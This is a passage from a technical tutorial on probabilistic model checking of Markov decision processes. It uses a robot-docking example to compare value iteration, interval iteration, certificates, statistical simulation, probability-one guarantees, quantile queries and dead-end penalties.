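with $x_s = 1$ for goal states and $0 \leq x_s \leq 1$ for the others. It may seem odd to look for a maximum probability by minimising. The inequalities require each state to be worth at least as much as each of its actions, and the minimisation removes any excess. In the hall, the door's inequality simplifies to $x_{\text{hall}} \geq 1$ and the ramp's to $x_{\text{hall}} \geq 0.9$, so the answer is again 1.

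Another method, policy iteration, starts with any policy, calculates its probability of success from every state, and switches to a different action wherever that would raise the probability. If the robot's first policy is to take the ramp, its probability of success from the hall is 0.9. Trying the door once and then taking the ramp if it fails would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, so the method switches to the door. Always trying the door succeeds with probability 1, and the method stops because no action can improve on that.

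### Value iteration and when to stop

Most tools use a third method, value iteration. It starts by assigning 1 to the goal states and 0 to all others. In each sweep, it computes new values by substituting the current ones into the right-hand side of the optimality equations.

After $k$ sweeps, the number for a state is the best probability of reaching the goal from there within $k$ steps. With no steps left, this probability is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With $k+1$ steps left, the agent takes one action and then has $k$ steps left, for which the previous sweep found the best probabilities. In the dock example, the best plan for $k$ steps is to try the door $k-1$ times and use the ramp on the last step, which succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8^{k-1}$. Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that memoryless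 policies do not suffice for goals with a deadline, and that a fixed number of sweeps solves such problems exactly.

Without a deadline, the numbers rise towards the value but may never reach it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. A common one is to stop once a sweep changes no number by more than some small amount. The table shows what happens in the hall if that amount is 0.01.

| Sweep | Result for the hall | Change in this sweep | Distance from the value |
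|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.9488 | 0.0128 | 0.0512 |
| 5 | 0.9590 | 0.0102 | 0.0410 |
| 6 | 0.9672 | 0.0082 | 0.0328 |

The program stops after the sixth sweep and returns 0.967, with an error of 0.033. A designer who required 0.98 would conclude that no policy is good enough, although "always door" succeeds with probability one.

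The error here is four times the last change, and the ratio grows as progress slows. Suppose there were no ramp and the door opened with probability 0.005. The first sweep would raise the hall's value from 0 to 0.005. That change is below the 0.01 threshold, so the program would stop and report 0.005, although the true value is 1. With a stricter threshold, the same problem would occur for doors that open even more rarely.

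Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem because it discounts later rewards. Each sweep then multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, which is below one, so the size of the last change limits the remaining error. Verification usually has no discount because docking late still counts as success.

In the dock example, graph analysis removes the problem by placing the hall in the winning region, so a tool that runs it first returns exactly 1 without any sweeps. This is one reason model checkers begin with graph analysis, which also leaves fewer states for the numerical phase. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* handles models whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, and its algorithms begin with the same graph analysis as for ordinary MDPs.

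Graph analysis does not help with states whose value lies strictly between 0 and 1. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small family of models that shows how large the error can be for such states. In every state, the agent can either gamble on an immediate outcome, winning with probability one half, or try to move one step along a chain, with an even chance of being sent back to the start. An agent that keeps trying the chain wins with probability two thirds, but value iteration needs a very large number of sweeps to get close to that value. With chains of length 20, ordinary value iteration returned 0.500 instead of 0.667 in both Storm and mcsta, two widely used model checkers.

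### Bounds from above

Value iteration approaches the value only from below, so its estimates alone don't show how large the remaining error is. If a second sequence approached the value from above, the gap between the two would bound the error. The obvious candidate starts at 0 for states with value 0 and at 1 for all others, then applies the same sweeps.

End components can prevent this second sequence from reaching the value. Suppose the robot in the hall can only wait there or take the ramp. Its value is 0.9, but the optimality equation is now

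$$x_{\text{hall}} = \max(x_{\text{hall}},\ 0.9),$$

and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. Iteration from below reaches 0.9 in one sweep. Iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there, because waiting appears to preserve a chance of 1. In larger end components, several states can support one another's inflated numbers in the same way. This example also contradicts a theorem in Baier and colleagues' chapter, which states that the equations have a unique solution once every state without a path to the goal has the value 0. The least solution is still the right one.

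The remedy is to merge each end component into a single state before the numerical phase. An agent in an end component can reach any other state in it with probability one, so all its states have the same value, and merging them doesn't change that value. The merged state keeps only the actions that may lead out of the component. If there are no such actions and the component contains no goal state, its value is 0. In the example, the hall with the action "wait" is an end component. Merging it removes "wait", and the upper number falls to 0.9 in the first sweep.

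Interval iteration combines this preparation with the two sequences and stops when they are close enough. Suppose it runs on the original dock example without using graph analysis to find states of value one. The upper number for the hall stays at 1, which is the true value here, while the lower number rises as before. They come within 0.01 of each other at the twelfth sweep, giving the interval from 0.991 to 1. Ordinary value iteration stopped at the sixth sweep because its rule measured how much the number changed between sweeps, rather than how far it was from the true value.

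The proof that the gap closes uses the same argument as the proofs of probability one. After merging, every policy almost surely reaches either the goal or a state of value 0. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove that the gap after $i$ blocks of $n$ sweeps is at most $(1-c^n)^i$. Here $c$ is the smallest positive probability in the model, and $n$ is a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching one of these states. For the dock example, $n = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, so the formula guarantees a gap below 0.01 only after 44 sweeps, although 12 are enough.

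Interval iteration can still be slow. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gives a small example on which PRISM and Storm both needed roughly 300,000 iterations. Its method also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided, and uses this to calculate tighter bounds. Optimistic value iteration, a later method, first runs ordinary value iteration and then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. If a further sweep raises none of the guessed values, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the method resumes ordinary value iteration from below and guesses again later.

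### How often the tools are wrong

Hartmanns and colleagues compared these methods on 80 benchmark problems, 35 of which involve computing a probability and 45 an expected cost or reward. They had reference answers for 71 of the 80 problems and counted an answer as wrong if its relative error was above one in a thousand. They allowed 15 minutes for each problem.

| Method | Solved, no error found | Wrong | No result |
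|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary value iteration (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| ordinary value iteration (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| linear programming with the solver Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| value iteration with exact fractions (Storm) | 25 | 0 | 55 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but it gave wrong answers in five or seven of 80 cases, a serious drawback in a tool meant to give guarantees. In Storm, the methods with bounds removed the errors and took only modestly longer. In mcsta, however, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers and optimistic value iteration gave two. The paper attributes these at least partly to bugs in mcsta's code for merging end components, so a sound method can still give wrong answers if its implementation is faulty.

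Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but most implementations use floating-point arithmetic, which stores only about 16 significant digits. On the chain models, every floating-point solver that Hartmanns and colleagues tried failed once the chains were long enough. Stricter tolerances let two solvers solve longer chains, but no setting made them reliable for all lengths. If policy iteration evaluates each policy only approximately, a small error can also hide an improvement. In one of their examples, it may stop at a policy that succeeds with probability 0.1 when another succeeds with probability 0.5.

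Rounding also makes it risky to infer a probability-one guarantee from a numerical result. If each attempt at reaching a goal had a $10^{-17}$ chance of permanent failure, a program using ordinary floating-point numbers could report a success probability of exactly 1. Graph analysis would correctly show that success is not almost sure, because it does no arithmetic with the risk.

### Verified programs and checkable certificates

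There are two ways to protect a result from faulty software. One is to prove the whole program correct. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their proof starts from the definition of an MDP and extends to low-level code. The code rounds the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up, so rounding can widen the interval but cannot push the true value out of it. The proof does not guarantee that the interval becomes narrow, because with rounded numbers it may stop shrinking. Kohlen and colleagues built the code into mcsta and found it competitive in speed with unverified tools.

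The alternative is to let an unverified program calculate the answer and have a small verified program check it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, designed certificates for this purpose. A certificate for an upper bound gives a number $x_s$ for each state, with $x_s = 1$ at the goal, such that

$$\max_a \sum_t \delta(s,a)(t)\,x_t \leq x_s \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ outside the goal}.$$

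The values are the least solution of the optimality equations, so they cannot exceed numbers that pass this test. For the robot that can only wait or take the ramp, the numbers 0.9 for the hall and 0 for the foot of the stairs pass the test, which proves that no policy does better than 0.9.

For a lower bound, the reversed inequality alone would accept the false claim that this robot can succeed with probability 0.95, because waiting keeps the value at 0.95. The certificate therefore adds a small piece of qualitative reasoning by giving each state with a positive claim a finite distance to the goal. Some action must maintain the claimed probability and have a possible next state that is closer to the goal. Only waiting maintains 0.95, and it leads only back to the hall, so no finite distance works and the checker rejects the claim. With the door available, a claim of 1 passes, because trying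 the door maintains it (0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1) and may lead directly to the dock.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that every valid certificate gives a correct bound, and generated a verified checker that calculates with exact fractions. They extended Storm to produce certificates and tested it on benchmark problems. Either exact policy iteration or their best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding, and careful rounding reduced their number. Certificates typically made exact policy iteration at most twice as slow, and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as slow. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. The checks also exposed bugs in the new code during development.

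The certificate covers only the MDP that the checker receives. Unverified software builds that MDP from the designer's description, and the certificate would not reveal an error in this step. The method also handles only reachability and expected rewards. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to several temporal-logic requirements at once and includes an implementation.

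### What the two questions cost

On a finite MDP, deciding whether a goal can be reached with probability one and computing the maximum probability of reaching it both take polynomial time. For LTL specifications, both problems face the same growth in the size of the automaton. Computing the maximum probability is therefore not in a harder complexity class, but linear programming is the only method known to guarantee polynomial time. Value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time in the worst case, though they were usually faster than linear programming in Hartmanns and colleagues' tests.

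The more practical difference is that the numerical methods are sensitive to the probabilities. If the door opened with probability one in a million, value iteration would need about 4.6 million sweeps to get within 0.001 of the hall's value, while graph analysis would still take two rounds.

PRISM and Storm therefore run the graph analysis first and calculate probabilities numerically only for the remaining states, usually with some form of value iteration. Storm does not let users switch the graph analysis off in this setting. But in mcsta, where users can switch it off, Hartmanns and colleagues found that it consistently slowed down some of their benchmarks.

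No numerical method was best in every case. Value iteration was wrong on many of the 200 models from a runtime-monitoring application, in which many transitions lead back to the starting state. Policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better on these models. Storm users can choose among all these methods. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) also shows how to run the tool from Python and extract the policy that attains the calculated probability.

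### Estimating the probability by simulation

All the methods so far need the whole model in memory, which is impossible for many realistic systems. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs and counts how many succeed. This method's memory use need not grow with the number of states.

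The result is an interval with a confidence level, such as 95%. A procedure is sound if, in repeated use, its intervals contain the true probability at least that often. A bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 tells us how many runs are enough. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, it suffices to simulate

$$k \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

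runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 18,445 runs, whether the model has three states or a trillion. Each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies the number by 100.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools do not achieve their stated confidence level, usually because they calculate the interval from a normal approximation. Suppose a robot that has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on the ramp succeeds in all ten simulated runs, which happens about 35% of the time. The normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width at 1, which excludes the true probability. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. They also warn against checking after each run whether the interval is narrow enough to stop. As with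 value iteration, a plausible stopping rule can invalidate the result, in this case because the interval's width depends on the same random outcomes as the estimate.

Simulation cannot establish probability one. After a thousand successes in a thousand runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval extends from about 0.996 to 1. More successful runs raise the lower end, but it never reaches 1. A one-in-a-billion risk will almost certainly not appear in a thousand runs. Simulation also estimates only the success probability of the policy being simulated. This gives a lower bound on the best achievable probability but does not show whether another policy would do better.

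Specifications without a deadline are also harder to check by simulation, because they do not determine when a run should end. If the robot must dock within 50 steps, the simulator can stop after 50 steps. If the robot only has to dock eventually, a run in which it has not docked yet may still succeed. Counting unfinished runs as failures would make the estimate too low, and simulation without other information cannot distinguish a door that rarely opens from one that never opens.

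To end a failed run correctly, the simulator must detect that the run has entered a part of the model from which it cannot reach the goal. It can do this statistically if it has a lower limit on the model's positive probabilities. Suppose that limit is 0.2 and the robot has tried a door 50 times without leaving the hall. If there were any way out through that door, this would happen with probability at most $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.000014, so the simulator can treat the robot as trapped with little risk of error. For traps made up of many states, however, it must store the states the run has visited. Budde and colleagues point out that this list can grow as large as the model itself, which defeats the purpose of simulation. Their tool relies on every trap being a single state that a run can never leave, such as the foot of the stairs, which is the case in most verification models.

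## What does a probability-one guarantee leave unsaid?

Suppose the robot in the hall has enough battery for only three more steps. "Always door" docks with probability one if time is unlimited, but it docks within three steps with probability only 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Taking the ramp at once raises the probability to 0.9. The best plan for three steps is to try the door twice and then take the ramp, which docks with probability 0.936. This plan has no probability-one guarantee, because the robot falls down the stairs with probability 0.064. A designer who accepted only probability-one guarantees would therefore choose "always door", and the robot would run out of battery in the hall more than half the time.

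### Success can take arbitrarily long

The success probability of "always door" first exceeds the ramp's 0.9 at the eleventh step, when it reaches 0.914. With $k$ steps available, "always door" fails with probability $0.8^k$, compared with $0.1 \times 0.8^{k-1}$ for the best plan for that deadline, so it is eight times as likely to fail whatever the deadline.

Small models can take far longer than this. Imagine a machine that tosses a fair coin once per second and stops after 30 heads in a row. It needs only 31 states, one for each length of the current streak, and it stops with probability one. Let $E_n$ be the average number of tosses it takes to get $n$ heads in a row. The machine must first get $n-1$ heads in a row and then toss once more, and half the time that toss lands tails and it has to start again. Therefore

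$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2 = 2^{n+1} - 2.$$

Getting 30 heads in a row takes an expected $2^{31} - 2$ tosses, or about 2.1 billion, which is 68 years at one toss per second. Getting 40 in a row takes about 70,000 years. Graph analysis shows only that the run occurs with probability one, and that result is the same for one head as for forty.

The average is at least finite here, as it is for every memoryless policy that succeeds almost surely in a finite model. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, give an explicit limit. Suppose the policy succeeds almost surely from every state, each state has a path of at most $D$ steps to the goal, and no positive transition probability is below $p_{\min}$. Then the expected time is at most

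$$\frac{D}{(p_{\min})^D}.$$

The proof divides the run into blocks, as the lemma behind the probability-one proofs does, and gives an upper limit on the average time. For "always door" the limit is 1/0.2 = 5 steps, which equals the true average. For 30 heads in a row it is about 32 billion tosses, 15 times the true average. In a 100-state model that Akshay and colleagues tested, a single rare transition raises the expected time to 10,666.7 steps when the run begins in the worst starting state.

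The limit also applies to policies with finite memory, since one can make the memory part of the state, but not to policies with unlimited memory. Suppose the robot can wait in the hall, and waits $2^n$ steps after its $n$-th failure. It still docks with probability one, because it keeps trying. But it reaches the $n$-th wait with probability $0.8^n$, so that wait adds $0.8^n \times 2^n = 1.6^n$ steps to the average, and the sum of these terms is infinite. Capping the waiting time makes the average finite again. In infinite models even a memoryless policy can have an infinite average, as the balanced random walk does.

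Repeated tasks have a related problem. Suppose the robot leaves the dock each time it arrives, then tries the door until it gets back in. It almost surely docks infinitely often. Each trip needs more than 100 attempts with probability $0.8^{100}$, about two in ten billion, but over infinitely many trips this almost surely happens infinitely often. The same is true for any fixed number of attempts, so no fixed waiting time covers every trip. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies *window* objectives, which rule out such gaps. From every point after some finite initial period, the agent's average payoff must reach a threshold within a bounded number of steps. If only docking earns a payoff, this robot almost surely violates every such requirement.

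### All policies that succeed almost surely tie

Suppose the hall has a second door, which opens once in a million attempts. A robot that tries only this door also docks almost surely, but after a million attempts on average instead of five. Qualitative analysis gives no reason to prefer the first door. The same would be true if the second door opened as often as the first but scratched the robot at every attempt.

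*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives a more realistic example, in which a commuter chooses between a car, a train and a bicycle. The car is fast unless traffic is heavy. The train takes 37 minutes, including the trip to the station, but may be late several times in a row. The bicycle always takes the same time.

| Option | Average time | Probability of arriving within 40 minutes | Longest possible time |
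|---|---|---|---|
| car | 33 minutes | 0.9 | 71 minutes |
| train, waiting as long as necessary | about 37 minutes | 0.99 | no limit |
| bicycle | 45 minutes | 0 | 45 minutes |

The commuter reaches work with probability one in all three cases, so qualitative analysis gives the same answer for each. But the car is best on average, the train is best for someone who must arrive within 40 minutes, and only the bicycle is certain to arrive within an hour. Finding the lowest-cost policy among those that succeed with probability one requires costs and probabilities, which qualitative analysis ignores.

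### An agent can satisfy a specification by doing nothing

If the robot's only instruction is "never touch the stairs", and it can wait in the hall, waiting there forever is certain to satisfy the instruction. A robot can also satisfy some specifications that sound more demanding by doing nothing. "Every time the battery runs low, the robot later docks" is true of a robot that stays switched off with a full battery, because the battery never runs low.

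Quantitative verification does not solve this problem, because the fault is in the specification. An agent that never moves avoids the stairs with probability one, so it passes every threshold and attains the maximum. A designer can test for this fault by checking whether a policy that never moves would pass, and can fix it by adding something the agent has to achieve, such as reaching the dock.

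The repair may turn a "yes" into a "no", because useful actions often involve some risk. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that may get stuck while searching for victims in rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable route, and delay can harm the victims. If the specification were only "never get stuck", the robot could satisfy it with probability one by staying outside, without rescuing anyone.

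### Do runs of probability zero matter?

"Always door" docks almost surely but not surely, because on one run the door never opens. Some philosophers hold that an event with zero chance cannot happen, in which case this run would not matter. Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argues against a principle behind this view, that every possible event has a positive probability. He considers a fair coin tossed forever. Let $x$ be the probability that every toss lands heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has probability one half, and heads on all the later tosses. The later tosses are an infinite sequence of the same kind, so the probability that they all land heads is also $x$. Hence $x = x/2$, so $x$ is zero, although the sequence is possible. Allowing infinitely small positive probabilities would not save the principle, because they do not satisfy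 the equation either.

Critics reply that the two probabilities may differ slightly, because the full sequence has one more toss than the sequence that starts with the second toss. This dispute matters little for engineering, because even if the run on which the door never opens had an infinitely small probability, that probability would be lower than any risk a designer could specify.

A more practical reason to disregard the run is that it is infinite, so nobody can observe it. The owner can only see that the robot is still in the hall after, say, fifty attempts, and this has a positive probability. An owner who worries that the robot will never dock should therefore ask how likely it is to miss a particular deadline.

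The failing run is also exceptional in a sense that does not depend on the door's exact probability. Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, call a system *fairly correct* if it meets its specification under some fairness assumption, such as "a door that the robot tries infinitely often opens at least once". Equivalently, the set of runs that meet the specification is large in a topological sense, which can be described as a game. Two players build a run together, taking turns to add a finite number of steps. A set of runs is large if the second player can always make the finished run belong to it. Under "always door", the set of runs that reach the dock is large, because after any number of failures the second player can add a successful attempt.

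Völzer and Varacca (2012), in *Defining Fairness in Reactive and Concurrent Systems*, prove that an ω-regular specification is large in this sense exactly when it has probability one, provided the probabilities satisfy a boundedness condition, as they do in finite models. In infinite models the two can differ. In the random walk that moves away from the goal with probability 0.51, the second player can always bring the walk back, but without that player there is a positive probability that the walk never returns.

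In a finite model, an almost-sure guarantee fails only if a possible outcome never occurs despite infinitely many chances. This could happen in a real environment if somebody is holding the door shut or the lock has broken. Gaba points out that a strategy that does well against a random environment has no guarantee for the worst case, and that designers may want both good performance and a worst-case guarantee. The difference between "surely" and "almost surely" therefore matters whenever we doubt that chance controls the outcome.

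Even when chance controls the outcome, a run of probability zero can show that a model is unrealistic. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (Sproston, 2026) gives an example with clocks. The agent has one unit of time to reach a location. Each attempt succeeds with probability one half and must take some time, however little. By making the attempts shorter and shorter, the agent can reach the location with probability one. But if every attempt fails, the agent makes infinitely many attempts within one unit of time, which no machine can do. If the modeller requires time to continue without limit on every run, the agent must give up after finitely many attempts and can no longer reach the location with probability one. The agent keeps its guarantee if the modeller requires this only with probability one, but the guarantee depends on a policy that no machine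 could carry out.

Sometimes a rarely used fallback can turn "almost surely" into "surely". *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) describes a policy of this kind, which also works for the dock. Suppose the robot must dock every night, and it can call a person who will always come and carry it there. On night $i$ it tries the door enough times to bring the chance of failure below $2^{-i}$, and calls for help if every attempt fails. On the tenth night this takes up to 32 attempts. The robot then surely docks every night. It also almost surely calls for help only finitely often, because the expected number of calls over all nights is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The policy has to remember how many nights have passed, and Berthon and colleagues prove that their example requires infinite memory.

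### Probability-one guarantees combine without loss

Suppose a single policy meets each of the specifications $\Phi_1, \Phi_2, \ldots$ almost surely. Then it almost surely meets all of them together, since

$$\Pr(\text{some } \Phi_i \text{ fails}) \leq \sum_i \Pr(\Phi_i \text{ fails}) = 0.$$

This holds even for a countably infinite list. A system with finitely many basic properties has only countably many LTL formulas, so with probability one the run simultaneously satisfies every formula that the policy satisfies almost surely.

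The argument fails for uncountable collections. If a fair coin is flipped forever, the resulting sequence almost surely differs from any particular sequence named in advance. But it cannot differ from every possible sequence, because it is one of them.

Guarantees with thresholds below one weaken when combined. If a policy meets each of 100 specifications with probability 0.99, the same inequality bounds the probability of violating at least one by 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the guaranteed chance of meeting them all is 0. A policy that picks one of the 100 specifications at random and violates only that one reaches this worst case, since it meets each with probability 0.99 but never meets them all. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.366. To guarantee a 0.99 chance of meeting all 100 without assuming independence, a designer would need 0.9999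 for each.

The difference also matters when an agent repeats the same task. If a robot succeeds on each daily trip with probability 0.99, independently of the others, its chance of going a year without a failure is only about 0.026. If it completes each trip with probability one, it also completes all of them with probability one, though some may take a very long time.

The rule applies only to guarantees that hold under the same policy. In Sproston's example with clocks, the agent can reach either of two locations with probability one, using a different policy for each. Another policy tries for the first location once and goes to the second if that fails, reaching each with probability one half. If both locations are final, their probabilities add up to at most one, so no policy can reach both with probability one. Correct certificates that the agent can achieve each of two goals almost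 surely therefore do not imply that it can achieve both.

We can check whether one policy can achieve several goals almost surely by joining them with "and" into a single specification and running the usual qualitative analysis. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) also treats lists in which some properties must hold with probability one and others only with positive probability. Its method again deletes the parts of the model from which the agent cannot keep its guarantees. If what remains contains a suitable target for each positive-probability property, a single policy can give every target a nonzero chance of being reached, and any nonzero chance is enough.

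### Queries about time and cost

The simplest way to include time is a *time-bounded* query, which asks for the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. Baier and colleagues give the example of a lossy channel that must deliver each message within three attempts with probability at least 0.98. The same method works for costs. Each state gets a counter that records the agent's total cost so far, and one then computes the probability of reaching the goal before the counter exceeds the limit. Randour and colleagues note that the new model grows in proportion to the limit, so a limit of one million can make it about a million times larger. They also report that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an algorithm that stays fast for very large limits is unlikely.

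The answer to an *expected-time* query is the lowest average time to the goal. By convention, a run that never reaches the goal takes infinitely long. In the dock example, any policy that may take the ramp therefore has an infinite expected time, although the ramp takes only one step when it works. Only "always door" has a finite expected time, which is five steps. Linear programming solves such problems in polynomial time, and a memoryless policy attains the minimum.

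Expected time can be much harder to determine for a whole family of systems than for one finite model. Herman's self-stabilising algorithm, for example, lets a ring of processes recover from faults with probability one. In 2005, McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations have the longest expected recovery time. Model checking supported the conjecture, but proving it took more than ten years (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025).

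The number of steps can also be a poor measure of time. If a lock doubles its delay after every failed attempt at the door, the robot still needs five attempts on average, but its expected waiting time is infinite. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) therefore defines expected time by the clock rather than by steps, and treats it as a separate question from almost-sure reachability.

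A *quantile* query fixes the probability and finds the deadline. Ummels and Baier (2013) studied such queries in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* after an operating systems group told them that the question was a natural one in its work. An engineer may want to know how long a process must wait to get access to a shared resource with probability above 0.9, or how much energy a platform needs to complete its tasks with probability above 0.98. The table compares the queries for the robot in the hall.

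| Query | "Always door" | Best possible | Policy that attains the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability of ever docking | 1 | 1 | always door |
| probability of docking within 3 steps | 0.488 | 0.936 | door twice, then ramp |
| probability of docking within 11 steps | 0.914 | 0.989 | door ten times, then ramp |
| expected number of steps | 5 | 5 | always door |
| shortest deadline met with probability 0.99 | 21 steps | 12 steps | door eleven times, then ramp |
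| shortest deadline met with probability one | none | none | none |

The last row would have a number only if the robot could dock surely, because "surely" and "almost surely" are equivalent for deadlines, as they are for safety.

Each sweep of value iteration computes the best probability for a longer deadline, so one can find a quantile by repeating the sweeps until that probability reaches the required level. If no policy reaches that level, the search would never end. Ummels and Baier therefore prove an upper limit on the quantile, after which the search can stop. Their algorithm takes exponential time in general. For deadlines that the agent must meet with probability one, they give a polynomial-time algorithm similar to Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths.

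A deadline query does not distinguish a robot that docks one step late from one that falls down the stairs. The best plan for a three-step deadline fails with probability 0.064, always because the robot falls. "Always door" misses the same deadline with probability 0.512, but the robot can still dock later. A quantile does not describe the runs that take longer than it. "Always door" docks within 21 steps with probability 0.99, and the remaining runs could in principle take 22 steps or a million. For such cases, Akella and colleagues recommend *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the slowest 1% of runs under "always door", it is 25.6 steps.

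## What can be said when no policy succeeds with probability one?

A small change to the door removes the robot's guarantee. Suppose each attempt now docks the robot with probability 0.2, leaves it in the hall with probability 0.79 and drops it down the stairs with probability 0.01. The ramp works as before. The deletion algorithm removes the foot of the stairs, then "door" and "ramp", since both may lead there. The hall then has no actions left, so the algorithm removes it too, leaving only the dock in the winning region.

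So the qualitative answer for the hall is "no", which doesn't help in choosing between policies. A shield, a filter that blocks any action that would break a guarantee, would leave this robot with no permitted actions.

The policies still differ in their probability of docking. Under "always door" the robot docks with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) = 20/21, or about 0.952, because an attempt that leaves the hall is twenty times as likely to end at the dock as on the stairs. For the ramp the ratio is nine to one, which gives a probability of 0.9.

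| Policy | Probability of docking | Average number of moves before it docks or falls |
|---|---|---|
| ramp at once | 0.9 | 1 |
| door once, then ramp | 0.911 | 1.79 |
| door up to three times, then ramp | 0.927 | 2.91 |
| always door | 0.952 | 4.76 |

The safest policy is also the slowest, and someone has to decide whether five percentage points are worth nearly four extra moves.

### Why expected cost breaks down

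AI planners usually look for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state, which rules out dead ends. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, object that this assumption excludes many real problems, such as that of a robot in a building with staircases.

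Suppose every time step costs 1, including those the robot spends at the foot of the stairs. A robot that has fallen never docks, so its total cost is infinite. The robot falls with probability 1/21 under "always door" and 0.1 under the ramp policy, so both have infinite expected cost, as does every other policy.

One could stop counting moves when the robot falls, but then falling becomes a quick way to finish. If the robot could also jump down the stairs in one move, jumping would take as few moves as the ramp and fewer than the door. Averaging only over successful runs is no better, because a route that docks in one move with probability 0.01 and otherwise drops the robot would score as well as the ramp.

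Kolobov and colleagues distinguish three cases, and the easiest is *avoidable* dead ends. The original dock example is an instance of this case, because a robot that starts in the hall and always tries the harmless door never falls. Expected cost then works as intended, because it is finite only for the policy "always door".

The difficulty in this case is computational. Value iteration over all states never converges, because the cost estimate at the foot of the stairs rises by 1 in every sweep. Heuristic search avoids this by starting from cost estimates that are too low and updating only the states that the current best plan can reach. The estimates for dead ends then grow until the plan avoids those states.

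### Putting a price on failure

When no policy can rule out a dead end, one option is to charge a finite penalty $D$ for ending up in one. With a cost of 1 per move, the expected costs from the hall are

$$\text{always door: } \frac{1}{0.21} + \frac{D}{21}, \qquad \text{ramp: } 1 + 0.1\,D.$$

The two routes are equally bad at $D = 79/1.1$, or about 72. If a fall is as bad as 50 moves, the ramp is as bad as 6 moves on average and the door about 7.1, so the robot should take the ramp although it is twice as likely to fall there. If a fall is as bad as 100 moves, the averages are 11 for the ramp and about 9.5 for the door, so the robot should use the door.

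With a plain penalty $D$ for dead ends, a state that can still reach the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and leads to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost there is $(1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon(D+1) = D + \varepsilon$, which is more than the dead end's cost of $D$. A larger $D$ doesn't help, because the difference is always $\varepsilon$.

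Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state for a penalty $D$, so that no state has a cost above $D$. They compare this to a music fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get the fan there in time, while a cheap flight with a layover might not. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the cheap flight, or stay at home if even that flight is too expensive. In the dock example, the robot should give up at once if $D$ is below about 1.1, because the cost of the ramp would then exceed the penalty.

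Giving up works like an extra action that costs $D$ and leads straight to the goal. With this action, the agent can reach the goal with certainty from every state, so the standard theory applies again. Existing algorithms only need to cap every cost estimate at $D$.

The optimal cost does not determine how often the agent fails. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with a dead-end penalty of $D = 4$, in which one action always reaches the goal at a cost of 3, and another costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. Both have an expected cost of 3, so both are optimal. Designers who use a penalty should also calculate the probability of success.

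### Probability first, cost second

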